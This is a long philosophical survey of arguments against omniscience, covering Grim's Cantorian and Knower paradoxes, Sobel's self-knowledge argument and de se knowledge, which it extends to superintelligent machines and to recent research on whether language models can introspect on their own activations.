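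In a review of Beall's book *Divine Contradiction*, Molto (2024) writes that philosophers still disagree about whether any contradiction can be true, but that the debate has moved on to applications. Beall, who in 2000 answered Grim without accepting any contradictions as true, now argues that it is both true and false that God is omniscient, and both true and false that God is omnipotent. In *God, gluts, and evil*, Beall uses this view to block the inference that God and evil cannot both exist.

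Bassford (2026) argues in *Theology for Equivocators* that LP should govern theology, for reasons unrelated to Cantor. Theists take their idea of God from the Abrahamic religions, Plato and Aristotle, and he thinks these sources conflict, for example about whether God is a person.

*Divine Foreknowledge and Human Freedom* (2021) applies the approach to the older problem about freedom. It treats the argument that God's foreknowledge rules out human freedom as sound, but keeps both the foreknowledge and the freedom. On this view, it is both true and false that God foreknows that Jones will mow his lawn, and both true and false that Jones is free to do otherwise.

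## Does it help to claim less than omniscience?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most widely accepted recent reply to the argument about Jones's lawn is to accept it and deny that God knows what Jones will freely do. William Hasker, Richard Swinburne and Peter van Inwagen have each defended something close to the view that God knows every truth God can know. There are also arguments for excluding truths tied to "now", and truths tied to "I", which perhaps only the speaker can know. All these views are forms of restricted omniscience.

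Open theists such as John Lucas and Dale Tuggy propose a different change. In the version Lampert and Waldrop discuss, some propositions about the future are neither true nor false. If it is not yet true that Jones will mow his lawn, and not yet true that he won't, God can know every truth without knowing what Jones will do.

Grim reserves the word "omniscience" for knowing every truth. A theist might give up the word and claim less to escape his arguments, so it matters whether those arguments also apply to the weaker claims.

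### What counts as knowable?

"Every truth that God can know" is hard to define. Alexander Pruss argued in *From restricted to full omniscience* (2010) that any being that can reason and knows all knowable truths knows all truths. Suppose it is raining, God knows this, and Jones will mow his lawn tomorrow.

1. Consider the proposition that either it is not raining or Jones will mow his lawn. It is true, because Jones will mow his lawn.
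2. God could have known this proposition. If it had been dry, God would have known that it was not raining, and the either-or proposition follows from that.
3. So the proposition is a truth that God can know, and God therefore knows it.
4. God also knows that it is raining, and so can deduce that Jones will mow his lawn.

The same reasoning works for any other truth in place of the one about Jones.

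*Restricted Omniscience and Ways of Knowing* answers that a truth is knowable only if some way of knowing it is available in the actual circumstances. God could deduce the either-or proposition from the lack of rain in dry weather, but nobody can know it that way when it is raining, so step 3 fails. This seems right, but it requires an account of when two ways of knowing are the same. If God knows everything by a single direct awareness of reality, as Alston thought, an opponent can say that the same way of knowing is available in both kinds of weather.

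### Trivial truths

Grim's original argument does not threaten restricted omniscience. If God does not know some truths, it does not matter that there is no set of all truths. Lampert and Waldrop therefore look for a smaller collection of truths that God still knows on every restricted view. They choose the true self-identities, such as that 2 is 2 and that Hesperus is Hesperus.

For each set of true self-identities, there is the truth that the set is identical to itself. That truth is also a self-identity, and different sets give different ones. Menzel used the same truths in his version of the Russell–Myhill paradox. The earlier argument about R therefore also shows that there is no set of all true self-identities. Nor is there a set of all the truths that God can know, because it would include the self-identities, and the axiom of Separation would then yield a set of them. Leaving out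 truths about free actions, or truths tied to "I" and "now", makes no difference, because even a being that knew only that each thing is itself would know too many truths to form a set.

Lampert and Waldrop direct this conclusion only at views that imply a set of everything God knows. A defender of restricted omniscience can say, as Plantinga did about all truths, that God knows each of these truths without there being a set of them. The plural version of the argument then returns, because any things whatever are identical to themselves. The defender has to let some pluralities share a truth or restrict plural comprehension. The defender could also posit a proper class of self-identities, with the same drawbacks as a proper class of all truths. On the coarse-grained view the problem disappears, because all self-identities are the same truth.

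Defenders of classical and restricted omniscience can give the same replies to Grim's argument about sets, so it gives no reason to prefer restricted omniscience. Lampert and Waldrop show this with two arguments. One theist reasons that God is omniscient in some sense and Grim has refuted the classical sense, so a weaker sense must be correct. Another can reason that the generalised argument has refuted the weaker senses, so the classical sense must be correct. Neither argument is stronger, so anyone who wants to limit God's knowledge needs a different reason, such as human freedom.

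### The Divine Liar

Grim's other arguments do not mention sets or sizes. Grim (1983), in *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, introduced a family of sentences modelled on the Liar paradox. The strengthened version is

N: God does not believe that N is true.

Suppose that God believes all truths and nothing else.

1. If N is true, then God does not believe that it is true. So there is a truth that God does not believe.
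2. If N is not true, then God does believe that it is true. So God has a false belief.

We can put any other name in place of "God", so Grim concluded that no being is omniscient.

Lampert and Waldrop think that open theists can reject this argument because it assumes that N is either true or not true. But as *Should God believe the Liar?* points out for its own version, the contradiction follows even in intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle. Step 1 shows that supposing N true leads to a contradiction, so in that logic N is not true. If N is not true, God does not believe it, which is what N says. An open theist therefore also has to restrict the rule that we may deny whatever leads to a contradiction.

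Restricted omniscience does better. Its defender can say that N is true and that God does not believe it. N would be false if God believed it, so it is one of the truths that God cannot know.

However, this answer contains a proof of N. If God believed N, then N would be true, since God has no false beliefs, and so God would not believe it. Therefore God does not believe N, and N is true. If God can follow this short proof, God believes N after all.

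### The Knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960. They called it the Knower, and they reached it by simplifying the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test that the pupils will not be able to predict. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, applied it to omniscience. It uses three principles about a knower:

- Accuracy: if the knower knows something, it is so.
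- Self-trust: the knower knows that accuracy holds.
- Closure: if the knower knows something, the knower also knows whatever follows from it.

The argument needs a sentence that refers to itself. Grim works in a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, so numbers can serve as codes for sentences. For any claim the system can express about a number, some sentence is provably equivalent to that claim about its own code number. So there is a sentence K that amounts to "The knower knows that K is not true".

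1. Suppose that K is true. Then the knower knows that K is not true, and by accuracy K is not true. So K is not true.
2. Step 1 derived this from accuracy and basic arithmetic. By self-trust the knower knows that accuracy holds, so by closure the knower knows that K is not true.
3. But this is what K says, so K is true.

No ordinary person satisfies closure, since nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. Limited time and attention seem to be the only obstacles, but Grim argues that an ideal knower without these limits is as impossible as a married bachelor. He also reads "the knower knows" as "it is possible in principle to know". All three principles still seem to hold on this reading, so the paradox affects the notion of the knowable that restricted omniscience relies on.

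### A shorter derivation

Lampert and Waldrop derive a contradiction from two assumptions, that God believes no falsehood and that God believes whatever is provable. They do not assume that God believes every truth. Their argument uses a Curry sentence like the one about God being Brazilian, namely the sentence C, "If God believes C, then 0 = 1".

1. If God believes C, then C is true, because God has no false beliefs.
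2. So, as in the earlier argument, if God believes C, then 0 = 1. This is what C says, so C is true.
3. We have now proved C, so God believes it. By step 2, 0 = 1.

The derivation never uses the law of excluded middle, so open theists cannot reject it on that ground. Defenders of restricted omniscience accept that God has no false beliefs and normally accept that God knows logical truths. Lampert and Waldrop conclude that the paradox comes from the idea of a perfect logical reasoner, regardless of how much else that reasoner knows.

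They are right that the extent of God's knowledge does not cause the problem. But step 3 requires more than perfect logic, because the proof of C relies on step 1, and logic alone does not establish that God would be right about C. To believe C because of this proof, God must also believe step 1. So the two assumptions include self-trust, as the Knower does.

### Ways out

In 1983 Grim suggested that such sentences express no proposition, so there is nothing for God to believe or fail to believe. He thought this might be the best defence of omniscience, but found it awkward. If N expresses no proposition, then it is not true, and God does not believe that it is true. That conclusion uses the same words as N, yet the defender must say that they express a truth in the conclusion and nothing in N.

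By 1988 he thought the reply failed. He defined a new predicate, which applies to a sentence if it expresses a proposition the knower knows, and argued that the three principles hold for this predicate too. The defender can object to closure, because a sentence that follows from a known one might not express a proposition. But then a valid proof could begin with sentences that express truths and end with one that expresses no proposition.

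Grim gives a similar reply to those who treat "God knows that" like "it is not the case that", as a phrase that attaches to a sentence rather than describing it. He concedes that simple systems of this kind are consistent, which fits the earlier result that we can consistently state omniscience by quantifying into sentence position. But the paradox returns if we also allow names for sentences and a way to say what each one expresses.

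The logician Alfred Tarski proposed splitting "true" into a hierarchy of predicates, each applying only to sentences that use lower ones. We can split "knows" in the same way. The knower can then know₂ that whatever it knows₁ is so, but no knowledge predicate applies to sentences that contain it. In the Knower, step 2 would show only that the knower knows₂ that K is not true, while K is about what it knows₁.

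Like Russell's levels, this leaves no way to say that God knows the truths of every level. Grim points out that adding "known at some level" brings the paradox back, with the sentence "This sentence is not known at any level". Saul Kripke's theory does not fix levels in advance. It applies "true" in stages, starting with sentences that do not contain the word, and sentences like the Liar never receive a truth value. But Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", because we need a further language to say that the Liar is not true.

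A hierarchy is less of a problem for a defender of restricted omniscience. The claim that God knows every truth of the first ten levels concerns only a limited kind of truth, and the paradoxes do not refute it. But nobody has a religious or philosophical reason to think that God's knowledge stops at level ten.

Another option is to weaken "if" by rejecting contraction, as dialetheists usually do. This blocks step 2 of the Curry derivation, but ordinary reasoning uses contraction freely.

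The remaining option is to give up self-trust. The usual formal systems of arithmetic prove only truths, and they prove everything that follows from what they prove, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem they cannot prove that they never prove a falsehood. A knower could likewise have only true beliefs, and believe everything that follows from them, without believing that all its beliefs are true.

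The knower would lose less than it seems. If it believes that snow is white, it can also believe that it is right about this, because "if I believe that snow is white, then snow is white" follows from "snow is white". It only has to avoid believing conditionals of this form for some sentences that it does not believe, such as C.

On this answer, C is true and God does not believe it. That refutes classical omniscience, but restricted omniscience can allow it, so claiming less helps here. But a human convinced that God makes no mistakes can prove C, and so can know something that God cannot. A theist who thinks that God is perfect will probably also want God to know that God is infallible.

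### A machine that knows everything knowable

Instead of claiming that a superintelligence would know everything, someone might claim only that it would know everything knowable, or that it would reason perfectly. Pruss's argument shows that "everything knowable" is unclear until we specify which ways of knowing are available to the machine. If it includes whatever the machine could have known in other circumstances, the claim that it would know everything knowable may be as strong as the claim that it would know everything.

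The argument about self-identities is harder to avoid for a machine than for God. A theist can deny that God's beliefs form a set, but a machine's stored beliefs are states of a physical device, which do form a set. If different sets have different self-identities, some self-identity is missing from the store. The machine can still accept the general principle that everything is identical to itself and apply it to any set described to it. In that sense it knows the missing truths implicitly, and this may be all that "everything knowable" was meant to include.

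Perfect reasoning can mean that a machine accepts no falsehoods and would accept anything that follows from what it accepts. The Knower and the Curry derivation allow such a machine, but not one that also uses its own freedom from error as a premise in its proofs. For example, if a machine makes no mistakes, it does not accept the sentence "This machine does not accept this sentence", so the sentence is true. A second machine that assumes the first makes no mistakes can prove that the sentence is true, but the first cannot do so without making a mistake.

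## Can any knower know everything about itself?

A machine that accepts no falsehoods cannot accept the true sentence "This machine does not accept this sentence", so it misses at least one truth about itself. That sentence is peculiar, but the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that a knower cannot know everything else about itself either. Grim reported the argument in a note to his 1988 paper, and Sobel later discussed Cantorian problems for omniscience in *Logic and theism* (2004).

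### Sobel's argument

Sobel imagines a being that knows itself very well but need not be omniscient. If the being knows every member of a set of propositions, it also knows that it knows every member of that set. This knowledge is *de re*, meaning it is about the set itself and not about whatever fits some description.

Suppose that a being knows exactly three propositions: *a*, that snow is white; *b*, that grass is green; and *c*, that 7 + 5 = 12. The set {*a*, *b*, *c*} has eight subsets, from ∅ to {*a*, *b*, *c*} itself, and each contains only things the being knows. If the being knows everything about itself, it must know this fact about each subset. These are eight different facts, so the being must know at least eight propositions, which contradicts the assumption that it knows only three.

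If the being learns the eight inventory truths, it knows eleven propositions, which have 2,048 subsets, each with its own inventory truth. Even a being that knew nothing would still have one inventory truth to learn, that the empty set contains only things it knows.

Knowing infinitely many things doesn't help, because the diagonal argument about truths works here too. Let R be the set of inventory truths that the being knows and that do not belong to the sets they are about. If the being knew R's inventory truth, that truth would belong to R exactly when it did not, which is impossible. So the being knows every member of R but does not know, of R, that all its members are things the being knows, though somebody else could know this.

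Like Grim's argument about truths, this one assumes that the things the being knows form a set and that different sets have different truths about them. The first assumption is hard to deny for a person or a machine.

The coarse-grained view blocks the second assumption, though not quite in the way Beall described. Inventory truths are not all the one necessary truth, because what a being knows could have been different. But suppose the being always knows whatever follows from what it knows, and let *d* be the truth that *a* and *b* are both true. Then the being knows every member of {*a*, *b*} in exactly the possible worlds in which it knows every member of {*a*, *b*, *d*}, so on the coarse-grained view the two sets have the same inventory truth.

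### The self-reflective mind

Grim's own argument about self-knowledge starts from language. A system of expression has objects, the things it is about, and predicates, which apply to those objects. In arithmetic, for example, the objects are numbers and "is even" is a predicate. Grim calls a system self-reflective if each of its predicates is also one of its objects. Arithmetic is self-reflective because numbers can serve as codes for predicates.

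A self-reflective system has at least as many objects as predicates. Grim treats a property as the set of objects that have it, so by Cantor's theorem there are more properties than objects. There are therefore more properties than predicates, so some property has no predicate. The system cannot express the truth that a certain object has that property, which Grim calls expressive incompleteness. The argument does not use axioms or proofs, so it applies to any language.

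The version for minds replaces predicates with concepts:

1. An omniscient mind can think about each of its own concepts, so it has at least as many objects of thought as concepts.
2. There are more properties of those objects than there are objects.
3. So there are more properties than concepts, and the mind has no concept of some property.

Step 1 does not require omniscience, because many ordinary minds can think about their own concepts.

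Adjectives give a simple example. "Short" is a short word, so it describes itself, while "long" is not a long word. No list of adjectives can include one that describes exactly the adjectives on the list that do not describe themselves, because that adjective would describe itself exactly when it did not. We can invent a new adjective for those words, such as "heterological", and add it to the list, but the longer list then lacks an adjective for exactly those of its own members that do not describe themselves.

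Grim also argued that a mind can miss truths that it is able to express. Suppose a mind has a concept U, which applies to exactly those concepts that the mind does not know to apply to themselves. If U did not apply to itself, the mind would know that U applies to itself. But only truths can be known, so U would apply to itself after all. U therefore applies to itself, and by definition the mind does not know this. A mind that can follow this proof and trusts its own accuracy faces the Knower paradox.

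Grim found the first argument more persuasive because the second requires knowers to resemble formal systems more closely. That requirement is less of a problem for a machine, which may well store its concepts and conclusions as a formal system does.

### Properties worth knowing

Step 2 counts every set of objects as a property, however arbitrary. For example, we could form a set by tossing a coin for each of infinitely many concepts and including the concepts whose coins land heads. This set almost certainly follows no rule, so we could specify it only by listing the infinitely many results. It is hard to see what a mind lacks if it has no concept for this set. Someone who counts something as a property only if a finite description can pick it out will reject step 2, because there are no more finite descriptions than whole numbers.

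Restricting properties to describable ones does not remove the property that the diagonal argument finds, because "is a concept that does not apply to itself" is a short description. But this phrase picks out a definite collection only when it is settled which concepts it covers. Given a definite stock of concepts, we can form a new concept that applies to exactly those in the stock that do not apply to themselves. The new concept is not in the stock, and a contradiction arises only if we assume that it is. So whatever definite stock of concepts a mind has, it lacks one that it could acquire.

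### Rules instead of lists

Sobel's being fails because it has to know a separate truth about each set. But, as with the self-identities, a single general truth covers them all: every set of things the being knows contains only things the being knows. Any being that understands this trivial truth can know it.

A system can also work out the answer for a particular set when someone asks. Suppose a database holds *a*, *b* and *c*, and a user asks whether {*a*, *c*} contains only things in the database. The database looks up *a* and *c* and answers yes. It can answer all eight such questions from its three records, without storing the answers. With a hundred records there are about 10³⁰ sets, but no question takes more than a hundred look-ups.

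We ordinarily count the ability to answer a question correctly when asked as knowledge. Most people know that 4,317 is greater than 12, though they have never considered it. If we count this ability as knowledge for Sobel's being, the being knows infinitely many inventory truths, including one for every finite set, and his argument then applies to infinite sets. Nobody can ask the being about a set that has no finite description, such as one made by endless coin tosses, so the being cannot know that set's inventory truth this way.

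The being can infer from R's description that R contains only things it knows, but this is knowledge about whatever set fits the description. Sobel's argument shows that the being cannot also know the same thing *de re*, about R itself, which seems a very small gap if it is the only one.

A real machine stores finitely many items, so a list can specify any set of them, although there are so many lists that the machine could never go through most of them. For such a machine, Cantor's theorem implies only that it cannot store every answer at once.

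### Knowing one's own code

Some people would say that a machine knows itself completely if it knows its entire program. This is much less than knowing every truth about itself, because a program is a finite text. It might seem that no program could contain its own text, since the copy would need a copy inside it, and so on. But a program can use one piece of text twice, as this instruction does:

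Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole instruction.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) asks what an idealised machine can know about its own reliability if it knows its own code. The machine knows basic arithmetic and everything that follows from what it knows. Earlier work had shown that such a machine cannot know both exactly which program it is and that everything it knows is true. If it knew both, it could turn "I never know anything false" into a claim about what one particular program produces, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* program, without knowing which one.

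Alexander, by contrast, constructed a machine that knows its own code. For each number *n*, he wrote down a set of axioms that includes "I know exactly what program *n* lists". This axiom is false for most numbers, but a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that for some *n*, program *n* lists exactly what follows from the axioms for *n*. A machine that knows just those consequences therefore knows its own code. Everything this machine knows is true, but the axioms leave out that principle, and the machine does not know it.

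### Self-knowledge in stages

Sobel's being can gain self-knowledge in stages. Suppose it knows *a*, *b* and *c* at stage 1, and at each later stage it learns the inventory truths for all the sets of things it knew at the previous stage.

| Stage | Propositions known | Sets of those propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 2,051 | a number with 618 digits |

The being's knowledge of what it knows is always one stage behind, like the late knower's in the earlier example. At stage 2 it knows that {*a*, *b*, *c*} contains only things it knows, but it does not know this about the set of all eleven propositions. As with the membership truths, combining all the finite stages covers every finite set but no infinite one, so the being can take a further step and start again, which makes this kind of self-knowledge indefinitely extensible.

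Logicians have studied a similar series for formal systems. A system cannot prove its own consistency, but we can add the claim that it is consistent as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so we can repeat the step. Grim describes how Alan Turing and later Solomon Feferman continued this series past all the finite stages. Feferman found that one version of the series proves every truth of elementary number theory.

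Grim doubted that this result could provide a model of omniscience. Which truths a system in the series proves depends on how it describes the earlier systems as well as on its position in the series. Some descriptions are so indirect that, as Jeroslow pointed out, a system can prove that whatever fits the description is consistent without any indication that the description fits the system itself. Feferman showed that the series stays incomplete for more powerful logics. A program also can't run through every stage, because no suitable system of notation has a name for each one, as Alonzo Church and Kleene proved.

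Alexander describes something similar for an ordered family of machines, in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine below it. Each also knows that it and the machines below it are truthful, but it does not know its own code, only that it has one. Such a family cannot exist if the order descends forever, at least if the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals. So a machine can know both the exact code and the truthfulness of a machine below it, but it cannot know both about itself.

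### Would a superintelligence understand itself completely?

If complete self-understanding means knowing every truth about oneself, a superintelligence cannot have it, provided that truths are fine-grained and what the superintelligence knows forms a set. But we do not require this much for understanding other things. A watch with a hundred parts has about 10³⁰ sets of parts, and we do not expect a watchmaker to consider each set in order to understand the watch.

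A superintelligence might understand itself completely in the watchmaker's sense. It could have its whole program and a correct account of how its parts produce its answers, and use this account to find and correct its mistakes. Cantor's theorem does not rule this out. Alexander's result is a greater limitation, because it concerns something an engineer would want. A machine that reasons as his idealised machine does and knows its exact code could not also *prove* that it never goes wrong. It could still have good evidence that it is reliable, such as a long record of correct answers.

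Current AI systems fall short of the watchmaker's standard for different reasons. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, produce text by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation. Lindsey had told the model that this might happen, and asked it whether it detected an added "thought" and what the thought was about.

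At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey stressed that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Each of these failures concerns a single fact, whereas Cantor's theorem only rules out knowing all the truths of certain kinds.

### Training and prompting change the results

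Cantor's limit is the same for every knower, but the gaps in a language model's self-knowledge can change with training. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that adding a concept to a small model's activations makes it more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They therefore altered the activations for one sentence in a list of ten and asked the model which sentence it was. The smallest model, with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), was right 9.6% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. After they trained it on examples of its own altered activations, it was right 60.6% of the time. The skill transferred poorly. When the same model had to tell which of two sentences had received the stronger change, it averaged at most 52.2%, when guessing would give 50%.

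In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model throughout its training on whether it could identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Early on, the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1%), but a simple classifier trained on its activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. By the end of basic training, the model itself was right 89.6% of the time. So the information was present in the model long before the model could report it. The classifier did better than chance even on networks with random, untrained weights, which suggests that the task may require little general access to one's own workings. The results also depend heavily on where the change is made, and altering a later layer of the finished model reduced its score to 37.7%.

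A better prompt can sometimes help a model report what it detects in itself. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model denied that anyone had added concepts to its earlier context, although its activations showed signs of detecting them. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

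### Do the successes involve introspection?

A model could answer questions about itself correctly without examining its own state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of introspection test. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. In the other, models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the text, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

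There is also evidence that models have some advantage in describing themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' activations while keeping the text the same, and found that these changes caused the models' reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by unrelated models that gave the same answers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

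Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what particular patterns of activation in one model respond to. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, while a related model almost nine times its size scored at most 74.1. However, the previous version of the model scored 77.0, so the copy's advantage over the larger model may come from similarity to the model being described rather than from self-knowledge.

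In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran many of these experiments and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection, but that only the leading companies can test the models most likely to introspect.

Researchers at one of those companies have found that a model can report only part of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small collection of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that emerged during training without anyone designing it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude mentions the concepts in this collection when asked what it is thinking about, while its other internal representations are harder for it to report. Much more of Claude's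 processing happens outside the collection, just as most of the brain's processing happens outside awareness when a person reads a sentence.

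## Are there truths that only one knower can know?

Sobel's being cannot know the inventory truth for its own set R, but somebody else could. There may also be truths that only one knower could know. The main candidates involve *de se* knowledge, which is knowledge about oneself as oneself, typically expressed with "I". Grim used such cases to argue against omniscience without relying on Cantor's theorem, so replies about set theory, plurals or levels of propositions do not answer this argument.

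### Perry's shopper

John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but that belief didn't make him stop. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him stop either, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry also imagines seeing himself in a mirror and taking himself for someone else. He could then have thought, correctly, "He is making a mess", and he would have walked faster instead of stopping.

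Philosophers call words like "I", "now" and "here" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry argues that "I" does not just abbreviate a description that the speaker has in mind, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". A belief that this philosopher was making a mess would explain why Perry stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. And if he had forgotten that he had shaved, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

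The same thing happens with times and places. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts *now*. Two lost campers may agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

### The argument against omniscience

Norman Kretzmann applied such cases to God in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was Jones, who knows that he is in hospital. If Jones has amnesia, he can know this without believing that Jones is in hospital. He can also read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital without realising where he is or that the report is about him. Kretzmann concluded that only Jones can know what Jones knows when he knows that he is in hospital, so a God who knew it would have to be Jones.

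Hector-Neri Castañeda replied in 1967 that if God knows that Jones knows something, God knows it too. This principle seems right for most knowledge, since anyone who knows that Jones knows it is raining also knows that it is raining. But it is doubtful when Jones's knowledge is about himself. Grim reports that other philosophers firmly rejected the principle and that Castañeda gave it up.

Grim's own version appeared in 1985. Torre (2006), in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

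1. When I realise that I am making a mess, I come to know something.
2. Nobody else can know what I then know.
3. An omniscient being knows everything that anybody knows.
4. So nobody other than me is omniscient.
5. I am not omniscient either, so nobody is.

This argument would work even if there were only ten truths, provided that one of them was available to only one knower. But it requires that someone other than God has knowledge about himself, so it doesn't rule out omniscience for a God who existed alone, whereas Grim's Cantorian argument applies to a solitary God too.

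Critics dispute step 2. John Abbruzzese suggested that God lacks only the shopper's embarrassment, and that feelings are not knowledge. Grim answered that the argument works just as well when the knower feels nothing, for example when he realises that he is the man in the purple tie.

Grim argues in the same way about "now". A timeless being can know that the meeting starts at noon, but not what the professor knows when he hurries off at noon, that it is starting now. Franz Brentano had already observed that a God who knows all truths must know different things on different days: first that Brentano will write something, then that he is writing it, then that he has written it. A God who changes can know each of these in turn, so the argument about "now" refutes only timeless or unchanging omniscience. The argument about "I" applies to a changing God as well.

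### Lewis's two gods

The standard definition of omniscience covers only propositions, and in 1983 Grim thought this gave theists a possible defense. If what only the shopper knows is a proposition, nobody else knows every proposition. If it is not a proposition, God could still know every proposition, though Grim thought such a God would not be all-knowing.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. If one of them found out which god he was, he would gain knowledge without learning any new proposition.

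Lewis concluded that the objects of belief are properties, and that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in such a world has that property, so it corresponds to a proposition. Only one of the gods has the property of living on the tallest mountain, so a god who ascribes it to himself is not believing a proposition about which world is actual.

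The example may seem impossible, because a god who throws manna would presumably notice that he was throwing it. Lewis suggests that the gods might see every part of their world equally perfectly, and so be unable to tell where they are viewing it from. Either way, the objection supports Lewis, because a god who felt himself throwing manna would learn who he was from his own experience, not from his general knowledge of the world.

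Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, which is the coarse-grained view that Beall used to answer Grim's Cantorian argument. A theist who follows Beall therefore has to admit that a being could know every proposition without knowing where it lives. On a fine-grained view, one can say instead that each god fails to know some proposition, such as the one he would express with "I live on the tallest mountain". But then Grim can ask whether anyone else could know that proposition.

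The ability to think "I" is not enough to solve the gods' problem. *Essential Non-Indexical* describes a third god, who is otherwise omniscient and can think about herself as "I", but cannot think of herself as identical to anything she knows about in any other way.

### The same belief in a different state

Perry considered the view that some propositions can be expressed by only one person. He had no decisive argument against such propositions, but he believed in one world common to everyone and did not think his examples gave him a reason to abandon that belief. He proposed instead that we distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it.

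Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their carts, but their beliefs differ because each is about a different person. Perry and someone pointing at him believe the same thing about Perry, but they are in different states. Anyone can have Perry's belief, and anyone can be in his state, but only Perry can have that belief by being in that state.

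Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, is an example of how this works with time. He woke in the same belief states as before, including the one he would express with "I am a young man". But because so much had changed, most of what he now believed was false.

If Perry is right, God can know exactly what the shopper knows without being in the same mental state. Steven Boër and William Lycan similarly argue that "I am making a mess" and "He is making a mess" express the same content, and that only the practical rules for using the words differ. According to Craig (2000), in *Omniscience, Tensed Facts, and Divine Eternity*, Jonathan Kvanvig takes a similar view of time. He holds that "Today is 1 June 1984" expresses the same proposition as "Yesterday was 1 June 1984" does a day later, though people grasp it directly only on the day itself.

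Grim replied that these accounts leave the shopper nothing new to learn, although he clearly learns something. The shopper is also ashamed of what he has just learned, that *he* is making a mess, and not of the state he is in.

Grim is right that the shopper learns something, but this does not settle whether he learns a new proposition. Someone who finds out that Hesperus is Phosphorus also learns something, and Perry can say that in both cases a person comes to believe an old proposition in a new way. Anyone who counts two propositions as distinct whenever a person can know one without knowing the other cannot give this answer. They must say that the shopper learns a new proposition and explain how God could know it.

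### Individual essences and perspectives

Edward Wierenga's defence uses individual essences. A thing's individual essence is a property that it could not lack and nothing else could have. When Perry thinks "I am making a mess", he believes a proposition that involves his own essence. Roderick Chisholm had developed a similar account, on which nobody else can know such a proposition. Wierenga thinks that God can know it without believing that God is making a mess, because the essence in the proposition is Perry's.

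Torre raises two objections to Wierenga's account. First, he imagines realising at a party that his hair is on fire and jumping into the pool. On Wierenga's account, another guest could believe the same proposition without jumping, so the proposition no longer explains why he jumped. Second, the account gives the wrong result about Lewis's gods. Both gods know the proposition that combines the essence of the god on the tallest mountain with living there. The account therefore implies that the god on the tallest mountain knows that he himself lives there, but in Lewis's example he does not know which god he is.

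Wierenga later proposed a definition of omniscience based on perspectives, which are pairs of a person and a time. "I am in hospital" is true at the perspective of Jones during his stay and false at the perspective of Smith on the same day. An omniscient being must know, for every perspective, which propositions are true at it. It must also know, from its own perspective, the propositions that are true there. This gives the better result that neither of Lewis's gods is omniscient, because neither knows from his own perspective which mountain he lives on.

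On this definition, God doesn't need to know "I am in hospital" as Jones knows it. Grim can object that the definition leaves out what God cannot know, as other restricted definitions of omniscience do.

### Two ways to know what someone else knows

Torre instead defends omniscience with Lewis's theory. Suppose that Torre's hair is on fire at a party, and so is Susan's, on the other side of the party. Susan ascribes to herself the property of having her hair on fire, as Torre does to himself, so in one sense she knows what he knows. But she may have no idea that his hair is on fire. Sam, who can see Torre and runs to help him, ascribes that property to Torre, so he knows what Torre knows in another sense.

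Grim had argued that on Lewis's theory God would have to ascribe making a mess to himself, and would be wrong. Torre answers that this would be like Susan's knowledge, and that omniscience requires only knowledge like Sam's. Having both kinds of knowledge about Torre would require being Torre, so he concludes that omniscience cannot require both.

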